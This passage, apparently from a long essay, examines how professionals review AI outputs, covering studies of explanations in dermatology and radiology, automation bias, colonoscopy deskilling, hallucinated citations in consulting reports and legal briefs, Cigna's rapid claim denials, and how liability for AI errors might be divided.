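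Better diagnoses may not make patients healthier. The Hindustan Times article also mentions a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. The trial may have missed a modest benefit. But treatment can also fail despite a correct diagnosis, for example because the patient cannot afford the drug or stops taking it, or because the clinic has run out.

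### What professionals know that the system does not

The best-known case of professionals correcting a system comes from child protection. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) studied American workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which need an investigation. A computer system gave each case a risk score, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had an advantage over the system because they had heard what the caller said.

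The radiologists who read mammograms for Dratsch and colleagues had no such advantage. They had the same images as the supposed AI system, so a radiologist who disagreed with a suggestion had only her own reading to set against it. The call workers could notice that a low score did not fit a frightening story, without needing to know how the system worked or what had gone wrong with it.

If this is the right explanation, a professional's ability to catch errors depends heavily on what she knows beyond the AI system's input and output. The endocrinologist is better placed than a radiologist who receives only a still picture, because she can move the probe, feel the patient's neck and ask about his family. A lawyer who negotiated a contract will notice an omission in its summary that a colleague new to the case will miss. An auditor who has visited the warehouse may know that a stock figure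 is impossible. An organisation that saves time by giving reviewers only the system's input and output removes the information they would have used to correct its errors.

People can also be better than AI at reading the same evidence in unusual cases. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an experiment with images of skin diseases. The AI system did better than people when a disease looked subtle, but people did much better when symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unrelated. The system and the doctors therefore made somewhat different mistakes, which is necessary for each to correct the other. The same experiment produced some of the most detailed evidence on explanations.

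### Trust, agreement and rejection

An explanation can increase trust, agreement and correct rejection, which researchers sometimes treat as one thing. *Trust* is how far people say they are willing to rely on a system, *agreement* is how often their decisions match its output, and *correct rejection* is how often they override the output when it is wrong.

An explanation can look useful just because it leads people to agree with the AI more often. If the AI is more accurate than they are, agreeing with it more often tends to raise their accuracy, whatever their reason for agreeing. To find out whether an explanation helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones, researchers have to report results for right and wrong outputs separately.

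*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a German AI system whose explanations resemble those dermatologists give. Compared with a conventional AI system, it significantly increased clinicians' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Accuracy rose slightly, but not significantly. The researchers saw these results as a reason to use the system in clinics, but patients do not obviously benefit when a doctor becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

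A later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), did find a gain. The same 76 dermatologists diagnosed lesions first with predictions alone and then with explanations added, and they were significantly more accurate with the explanations (p = 0.013). The size of a dermatologist's gain was unrelated to experience. This is evidence that explanations help, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the dermatologists rejected more wrong predictions or just accepted more correct ones.

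### Explanations of skin diseases

Xu, Hu and colleagues reported the two kinds separately in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026). In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless. An AI system was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with working alone.

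| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Further down the table, people gained more when the AI system was right and lost more when it was wrong. The explanations made them agree with the system more without helping them tell its errors from its correct answers. Written explanations did better overall only because the system was usually right. If the effects stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than a bare prediction once the system was wrong on more than about 42% of the photographs.

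The wrong explanations were not obviously absurd. When the system mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma, the language model's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, a recognised warning sign. People without training could not judge whether the asymmetry was bad enough to matter. Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the system was right, participants benefited more from written explanations rated poor than from heat maps rated poor, so the fluency of the text seems to have persuaded them independently of its content.

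In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The AI system was correct about 79% of the time. The physicians' first choice was correct in 11.5% of cases without the system and about 33% with it, a rise of 21.5 percentage points. According to Xu and colleagues, who describe expertise as a "cognitive firewall", wrong predictions had minimal impact on the physicians, whatever explanation came with them. Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI system against their training, so they catch bad explanations.

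This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points of accuracy. If a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the system's wrong diagnosis, her accuracy doesn't change, even though she has followed the system completely. A test of whether physicians resisted bad advice would have to count how often they adopted the system's wrong diagnosis.

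For their second argument, Xu and colleagues compare the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. They call participants who answered correctly only when the AI system did "deferential", and a larger share of the students were deferential. But this definition mixes up deference with lack of skill, because a student who ignored the system and could not diagnose the few cases it got wrong would also count as deferential. For the same reason, it is not very surprising that deferential participants had been less accurate on their own.

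The physicians also left a lot of good advice unused. If they had always listed the system's diagnosis first, their first choice would have been right about 79% of the time instead of 33%. They included the correct diagnosis among their three choices in about 60% of cases, so many of them seem to have treated the system's answer as one possibility to consider. This was reasonable, because they had no time to learn that the system was much better than they were at diagnosing skin diseases from a photograph.

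Adding explanations to the AI's prediction did not make the physicians more accurate. Their accuracy rose most with the bare prediction, by 25.8 points, and least with the written explanation, by 17.7, though the difference could be due to chance. But written explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a specialist, so this could help even if her own diagnoses are no more accurate.

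Physicians also became more deferential when the AI system's suggestion came before their own judgment, especially if it included a written explanation, in which case the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls this the weak point in the firewall. Final accuracy across all the photographs did not differ significantly by whether the suggestion came before or after their own judgment. But Xu and colleagues report that when the system was wrong, both physicians and people without medical training did worse if they had seen its suggestion first.

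### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a language model. The others saw output from GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

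| Format | Model's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. For wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning there is a single figure, because none of them came with a correct explanation.)

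Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning did significantly better, by 7.2 points, than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped them identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, since radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with hardly any explanation.

Part of the gain came from more accurate advice, because GPT-4 was right for 80% of the patients instead of 75% when asked to reason step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model was right, the group with the reasoning still did better. The advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at patients for whom the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, though they point out that this leaves out the patients for whom the model's help differed most.

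The remaining effect is modest but useful. The radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often, without accepting more wrong ones. This is a better result than for people without medical training, who accepted more of both. The radiologists probably knew enough to recognise a good argument, even if they were no better at spotting a bad one.

The list of five did much worse. Lists of possible diagnoses are standard in medicine because they are supposed to stop doctors from settling on one idea too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options made the list look complete, so radiologists stopped thinking of others. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model's first choice was wrong about more patients in this format, and those extra patients may have had scans that would have misled anybody. But a gap between 30% and more than 60%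 is large enough to worry anyone designing such a list. The radiologists rated all three formats as about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have revealed the problem.

GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who saw its reasoning. So the experiment can also support deferring to the model, at least when a case consists of a paragraph of text and a scan.

### When checking is cheap

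*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) suggests why explanations so often fail to help people reject wrong answers. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, they will skip it and accept the answer. In experiments with mazes, explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check.

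This fits the experiments with doctors fairly well. A heat map over a mole takes almost no effort to look at, but the viewer must still decide whether the highlighted region is malignant. A written explanation is even harder to check, because each claim about the border or colour requires another look and some expertise. By contrast, an AI-drafted brief that links each citation to the relevant paragraph of the judgment saves the lawyer most of the work of checking, and she has a strong incentive to do the rest because a judge may read the brief.

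Mazes have definite answers and the people who solved them had no professional reputation to protect, so the theory needs testing on lawyers and doctors. The theory predicts that the endocrinologist would reject more of the thyroid tool's false alarms if its explanation included a short video clip of the specks from three angles than if it used a heat map, because she could check for trailing streaks in a few seconds. The clip would not help her find nodules that the tool failed to flag.

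### From experiments to practice

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they should be at work. They made up 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the 2023 mammogram experiment, nearly half of the outputs in the NHS study and half of the cases for one group of physicians in Pakistan. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the mammogram figures cannot be applied directly to practice, partly because of the error rate and partly because the AI system was not real.

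The difference could matter in either direction. A tool that is wrong about only 2% of patients makes fewer errors that could cause harm. By the invented figures for the endocrinologist, it would raise her accuracy from 80% to more than 89%. But that gain depends on her still noticing half of its errors. People soon learn to be suspicious when every third output is wrong, but they may stop checking if they see an error only every few weeks. An experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot measure this change, nor can it include enough cases to test a realistic error rate. At 2%, each doctor would have to review 600 patients to encounter 12 wrong outputs.

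Experiments also deprive doctors of information they normally use. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their physicians had no patient history and could not examine patients. This probably makes people look worse at correcting AI than they are. On the other hand, participants know that someone is testing them, and many have more time than they would in a clinic. The radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues had no time limit.

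Most of the randomised trials of language models used written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. In a written case, somebody has already selected the relevant facts. A wrong suggestion early in a consultation may lead the doctor to ask different questions and miss the evidence that would have exposed the error.

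*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, says that the controlled experiments on wrong AI suggestions come from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. Nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately incorrect suggestions during a live ultrasound scan, so it is unclear how well the endocrinologist would catch a wrong suggestion from her thyroid tool. She might do better than the mammogram readers because she can move the probe and look again, or worse because she chooses which images to capture and a flag could lead her to keep returning to the region the tool marked. In the chest X-ray experiments, clinicians followed incorrect advice even when the researchers had told them that the system was unreliable, so a warning in the tool's manual is unlikely to be enough.

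The results are harder to extend to lawyers and auditors. The errors they need to catch are more often omissions in long documents than wrong labels on images, and they can usually look things up. The mammography evidence suggests that omissions should be the errors they miss most. Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory predicts that they should do well with citations and figures that link to a source. Both predictions seem reasonable, but they are based on studies of radiologists and maze tasks.

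Some evidence comes from the treatment of actual patients and predates today's AI. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity have long printed an automatic interpretation on the tracing, which a doctor is supposed to check. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of tracings on which the machine had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians corrected the error in about three quarters of cases. They accepted it in the rest, although they had the tracing in front of them and reading one is a basic medical skill. In 10% of cases, the error led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

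## How sign-off becomes a formality and who answers for it

The clinicians who accepted a machine's false report of atrial fibrillation may not have looked at the tracing properly. Whether they did probably depended partly on how much time they had, how often the machine had been right before, and how much trouble it would have been to disagree. Such conditions can lead even a careful reviewer to sign off without checking.

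### Too little time for each case

Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that much of the work of ensuring that medical AI is safe falls to individual clinicians, who are poorly prepared for it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), which summarises his article, Price blames gaps in clinicians' knowledge of AI and the rushed pace of modern healthcare. This pace is worst in poorly funded hospitals, which are also the least able to test a tool before their doctors use it. Patients in these hospitals may therefore depend most on their doctors' review, even though those doctors have the least time for it.

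*Who's really in the loop* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) presents a Lancet viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that clinicians in low- and middle-income countries may have so many patients that a safeguard that relies on people always being available is unrealistic and possibly makes care riskier.

Reviewers have little time partly because organisations buy AI tools to save time, and every minute of checking reduces the saving. Suppose a general practitioner takes ten minutes to write a referral letter. An AI system drafts it in seconds, but checking the draft against the patient's record takes six minutes, so the saving is four. If the practice manager has planned for a saving of eight, the doctor has two minutes per letter and can only skim it, though nobody has told her to skip the check. Skimmed letters look the same as checked ones in the manager's figures, so the schedule seems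 to be working.

### Errors too rare to keep anyone alert

A reviewer learns how far to trust a system from the errors she notices, but she doesn't notice all of them. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time and she catches 40% of its errors. In every 100 outputs she sees two errors and misses three, so the tool seems to be wrong only 2% of the time. She relaxes a little and starts catching only 20% of the errors. Now she sees one error in every 100 outputs. The tool is still wrong 5% of the time, but it seems to have improved because she is checking less carefully, and this gives her a reason to relax further.

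Checking AI outputs can feel pointless even to a clinician who knows the true error rate. If 1% of outputs are wrong and a careful check takes three minutes, she will spend an average of five hours checking per error. She may reasonably decide that her patients would benefit more if she spent most of that time with them.

### When rejecting costs more than accepting

An override can be right for the patient and still be a bad bargain for the doctor. In the invented example at the start, a nodule that looked like a cyst had about an 8% chance of being cancer once the tool had flagged it. A biopsy is better for the patient if

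p × M > (1 − p) × B,

where *p* is the chance of cancer, *M* is the harm from a delayed diagnosis and *B* is the harm from a needless biopsy. If a delayed diagnosis is ten times as bad as a needless biopsy, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.92, so the patient is slightly better off without the biopsy.

A needless biopsy does the endocrinologist herself almost no harm, so for her *B* is close to zero, whereas overriding the flag always brings the extra work and possible liability that Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe. She is therefore personally better off accepting the flag, and would be even if the chance of cancer were 0.1%. This can affect her even if she isn't cynical, because at the end of a long clinic a slight doubt about her own reading may be enough to make her accept the flag.

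She may fear being sued more than the law warrants. HealthExec reports on an analysis, which Price co-wrote in the medical journal JAMA, of when physicians risk a malpractice claim if a patient is harmed. The risk is higher if they reject an AI recommendation that follows established guidelines or accept one that departs from them. In both cases, the risk comes from departing from standard care, not from disagreeing with the AI system. If the guidelines would not call for a biopsy of what she reasonably judged to be a cyst, her legal position is stronger than she may think. The same rule also discourages doctors from following an AI system that correctly departs from the guidelines.

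### Losing the skill needed to check

A reviewer who leaves a task to an AI system may gradually become worse at the task, and therefore at noticing the system's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel done partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

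*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp-detection system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on or off. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the roughly three months before and after the change. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

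| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to relying on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it.

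But the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways that the adjustment did not capture. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen without any change in how the doctors worked. The detection rate with AI also fits this explanation, since it was higher than the rate without AI in the same period but no higher than the original rate.

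In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) also thinks that differences between the patients probably affected the result. He or she adds that the researchers did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can considerably affect how many adenomas they find. The centres' rates were also low compared with the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

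"Deskilling" may be the wrong word even if AI did cause the fall. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change significantly over a short period when they consider whether something else might have changed over time. That is fair, but it also makes it hard to believe that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. A lapse in attention is more plausible, because a doctor who had a computer marking polyps yesterday may search less actively without it today. It is also unclear how much harm the lapse would have done, because the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

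A longer study, described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), found no such decline across 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors over three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Neither study was randomised, so the question remains open for experienced doctors.

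The danger may be greater for trainees. Natali (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, warns that if AI systems consistently provide the answers, trainees may not get to work through the difficult cases that would have taught them to diagnose on their own. A study like the Polish one could not detect this, because a doctor who has always worked with AI has no record of working without it.

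### What happened to pilots

Airlines met these problems decades ago. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), written by doctors and flight safety specialists, describes an "automation paradox" in which automation erodes people's skills and awareness, so they need more of it. One senior pilot called younger colleagues "children of the magenta line", after the computer-generated line on their displays, because they lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand.

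In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 were relying on the auto-throttle to control their speed as they approached San Francisco, not realising they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air and crashed, killing some of the passengers. The pilots could have read the speed from the instruments in front of them.

Ong and colleagues say that pilots can reverse the loss of skill by actively working on it. Airlines encourage them to fly by hand when conditions are easy, and the European Union requires 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Pilots are also taught to reduce the automation step by step or switch it off when they no longer understand what it is doing.

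The comparison has limits, some of which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. Aircraft are standardised, unlike patients, and aviation has better-funded central bodies to enforce safety. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system above a specified crosswind, but a language model has no comparable operating limits and may answer confidently when it is wrong.

Pilots also get faster feedback than doctors. A pilot who lets the speed drop finds out within seconds, but a doctor who wrongly approves a "benign" result may find out in three years or never. Experience alone may not reveal a decline in doctors' unaided performance, so someone needs to measure it. Ong and colleagues note that this rarely happens once doctors have passed their specialty exams. One exception is the UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade its images.

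### References that nobody opened

In May 2026, EY Canada, part of one of the Big Four accounting firms, withdrew a study of fraud in loyalty rewards programmes. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, had found 16 of the study's 27 references to be hallucinated, including a McKinsey report that did not exist. GPTZero also said that AI had written 72% of the study. The company has an interest in such findings, and an outsider cannot easily confirm the 72%. The references are much better evidence because anyone can look them up.

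If GPTZero's count is right, a reviewer who looked up three of the 27 references at random would have had a 94% chance of picking at least one hallucinated one. That would have taken a few minutes and required no expertise in fraud.

The condition of epistemic access was not met, since whoever approved the study apparently did not know that its references were false. A reviewer could have found this out by clicking on a link. An explanation of how the language model chose its words would not have helped. Fok and Weld would want people to verify this kind of output directly, which references already allow readers to do.

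Deloitte, another of the Big Four, had similar problems in 2025. Consulting.ca mentions a $1.6 million healthcare report for the government of Newfoundland that contained false academic citations. In Australia, Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a A$440,000 report on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report cited academic works that did not exist and quoted a court judgment with invented words. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem partly because the report credited a colleague with a book he knew she had not written. Like the child protection workers who had heard the caller's story, he had relevant knowledge from outside the document he was reading.

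Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect the Australian report's findings. That may be true, but it is an awkward defence, because it means the client paid for false citations that the findings did not depend on. If the findings did depend on them, they need new support. Either way, a reader could not have used the citations to judge whether the findings were sound.

Lawyers have the strongest incentive to check AI output, because their opponents and the judge can both look up what they cite. Still, by November 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 court cases involving AI-fabricated material. Many of the people responsible were representing themselves, but some were lawyers. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief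 were fabricated. He said he had written the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve it, and filed it without reading the result.

The lawyer had the authority to change every word and the training to check every quotation, but he did not know that ChatGPT might invent quotations. A warning about this might have helped him more than an explanation of any particular output. Opposing counsel had a motive to find errors and also missed the 21 fabrications, so a tired colleague could miss them too. The court refused to award opposing counsel their legal fees partly because they had not spotted the fabrications.

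### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether it considered the tests and procedures on a claim acceptable for the diagnosis. If it did not, a Cigna doctor could sign the denial. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to documents ProPublica obtained. A former Cigna doctor described approving 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds.

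Signing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, about two and a half working weeks for one doctor. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours. Cigna needed only a few doctors to sign that many denials because they were not opening the patients' files.

Cigna disputed ProPublica's account, saying that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that helped pay doctors faster, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Patients could still be left with the bill. Policyholders brought a class action in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of it to go ahead. The judge was deciding whether the claims were legally adequate, not whether Cigna had done what the plaintiffs alleged.

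PxDx followed fixed rules, so it was not opaque in the way a neural network is. Cigna could have explained each denial accurately and clearly in one line, such as "This test is not on the list for this diagnosis." A doctor who read that line would have known exactly what caused the output, but not whether the patient had needed the test, because that information was in a file she had no time to open. Time is one of the four conditions that Duke Health lists, and doctors had so little of it that the other three hardly matter here.

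The Cigna case is therefore evidence that causability alone does not secure informed judgment. An explanation can help only if the person who signs has time to compare it with the case under review.

### The case for holding the signer responsible

Courts and professional bodies generally hold the person who signed responsible. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that lawyers who use generative AI keep their ordinary duties of competence and of honesty towards the court. They may not let a tool do work that calls for their professional judgment. How much of the tool's output they need to verify depends on the tool and the task.

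There is a good argument for holding the lawyer responsible. He chose to use ChatGPT, could have checked the quotations, and signed a brief the court was entitled to rely on. If he could escape responsibility by blaming the software, his signature would be worthless in the cases where others need it. His client also can't protect herself, because she hired him to do work she could not do herself.

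The rule works well for quotations because the lawyer could have found the error, but it is harder to defend when the signer had no realistic way to find it.

### Faults the signer cannot see

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system is involved in an accident, even if the operator had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a situation they did not understand. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

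Lawton and colleagues (2024) warn that clinicians may become "liability sinks", who pay damages for an AI system's errors because patients find it easier to bring a negligence claim against a clinician than to sue a developer. A doctor could be a liability sink without being a moral crumple zone, for example if everyone agreed that the software was to blame but only the doctor was liable.

Price describes an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that performed well at the hospital where its developers had trained it but failed at others. It had learned features of the original hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor at another hospital who saw one wrong output at a time would have had no reason to suspect this. Price also notes that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020, so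 doctors often cannot tell whether a system's developers tested it on patients like theirs.

FDA guidance emphasises that clinicians should be able to review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment. That comes close to requiring causability, and Price doubts that clinicians can do it reliably. He suggests that hospitals give them a clear, limited role for now. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test whether AI systems work with minimal oversight by clinicians, including in places with few clinicians. A developer whose product passed could no longer claim that the doctor was the safeguard. But some tools would presumably fail, and regulators would then have to decide whether to keep them off the market or go back to relying on doctors.

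Abulibdeh and colleagues object that the usual model of oversight assumes a neutral reviewer who can detect any kind of harm. Some harms affect people who belong to several groups at once. Suppose a tool is wrong about 5% of patients overall but 25% of older Black women, who make up 2% of a hospital's patients. A doctor who sees 400 patients a year will see eight from this group, and the tool will be wrong about two of them. She would probably not notice a pattern in two cases, but the hospital could find it easily by combining the records of 50 doctors.

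The viewpoint makes three proposals:

- **Co-reasoning.** Clinicians should treat AI as one voice in their deliberations.
- **Community-owned governance.** Communities should have bodies with the authority to suspend harmful systems.
- **Institutional liability.** Responsibility should move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

The first proposal would do little for a doctor who has no time to deliberate. The second gives power to a community body that could see patterns across many patients, but only if it had access to the hospital's data and people able to analyse it. The third would change the incentives most and is also the most contested.

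### What liability does to care

The obvious objection to institutional liability is that people take less care when somebody else will pay. Suppose a careful check takes $40 worth of a doctor's time and reduces the chance of a $200,000 injury by 0.1 percentage points. The check prevents $200 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. If the doctor bears all the liability, checking saves her $200. If the hospital bears 70% of it, checking still saves her $60, which is more than the $40 of time. If the hospital bears 90%, checking saves her only $20, and she would skip it if she considered only the money.

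The reply is partly right, but it assumes that the check works. If the doctor cannot detect a fault, such as the pneumonia algorithm's reliance on its original hospital, checking does not reduce the chance of injury, and making her liable does not improve safety. Liability may even do harm, since a doctor who fears blame for errors she cannot see has reason to order needless tests or avoid a useful tool. Doctors also have motives besides money, including concern for their patients and fear of losing their licences, so they will still take care if the hospital pays.

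The reply also leaves out the employer's control over review time. Cigna's doctors could not have examined 300,000 files properly in 100 hours, however large their personal liability. If only the signer is liable, her employer gains by cutting review time and pays nothing for the resulting errors. An employer that shares the liability has a reason to give her enough time.

Dividing liability according to who could have prevented the error would make more sense than assigning it to whoever signed the form. The lawyer should answer for the invented quotations, because he could have looked them up. A developer should answer for a model that learned the wrong features, and so should a hospital that deployed it without local testing. An organisation that allows 1.2 seconds per case should answer for the errors that a proper look would have caught. Courts would still find liability hard to divide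 in some cases, especially those in which a doctor noticed something odd and did not pursue it.

Ong and colleagues want the clinician to remain accountable for the overall judgment, as a captain is for a flight, but they say that developers, safety engineers and organisations must share that accountability.

### Whom the public blames

Two 2026 studies by Choi, Kim and colleagues in *npj Digital Public Health* examined how people react when a hospital patient comes to harm (summarised by the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, where some of the researchers work). People were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, file a complaint and consider legal action when AI was involved than when only a human physician was. These reactions were weaker when the physician seemed to collaborate actively with the AI instead of simply relying on it.

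These results complicate the idea of a moral crumple zone, since participants still held the hospital responsible when a doctor was involved. The results also give hospitals a reason to care about how their doctors use AI, even where the law places most of the liability on the doctor. But people may respond to a real injury differently from how they say they would respond to an imagined one, and courts apply legal rules that the participants did not have to follow.

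The results also give hospitals a less welcome incentive to make doctors look engaged without giving them more time per case, because participants responded to how engaged the physician *appeared* to be. A hospital could have the doctor tell every patient "I have reviewed the AI's findings", or add a similar sentence above her signature. If a patient later came to harm, that statement might make a complaint less likely, even if the doctor had spent 1.2 seconds on the review.

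## Ways of organising review that leave room for judgment

To improve a doctor's review of AI output, a hospital can change when she sees the output, which cases she reviews and what she can ask the system. It can also test whether she is still checking the output.

### Judging the case before seeing the output

The simplest change is to hide the AI output until the professional has recorded her own judgment. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. Sterz and colleagues explain that people who have seen a high score selectively notice evidence that fits it. An endocrinologist who enters "cyst" before the AI's flag appears has at least examined the nodule without a warning beside it.

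The recorded judgment also helps to show how the AI output affected her decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes:

| First judgment | AI advice | She keeps her judgment | She changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

When an endocrinologist's final diagnosis is wrong and matches the tool's, she may have abandoned a correct diagnosis or made the same mistake by herself. A hospital that records only final decisions cannot tell which happened. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) criticises agreement with AI as a measure of reliance for much the same reason. Even if the hospital records her first judgment, that judgment does not show whether she relies on the tool when it matches the advice, because the advice gave her nothing to change.

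For numerical estimates, researchers calculate the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the endocrinologist puts the chance of cancer at 10%, the tool puts it at 50%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 20 of the 40 percentage points towards the tool's figure, so the weight she gave it is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the tool and 1 if she adopted its figure. A weight near 1 in every case would be a warning sign, unless she had good reason to think the tool was much better than she is.

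In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The experts did better overall with AI, but they replaced a correct assessment with the system's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. The system's figures influenced the final estimates almost as much as the experts' own first estimates. Some of the changes in their estimates may have had nothing to do with AI, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice.

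*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who could use the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who had to answer first scored 75% before seeing its opinion and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but on final diagnoses and next steps the physicians who started with the AI scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

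The conditions of this trial favoured seeing the AI's advice early, because the model scored higher than the physicians did alone and nobody had planted errors in its advice. The argument for forming one's own judgment first depends on cases where the advice is wrong. In those cases, Xu and colleagues' participants did worse if they had seen the AI's suggestion first.

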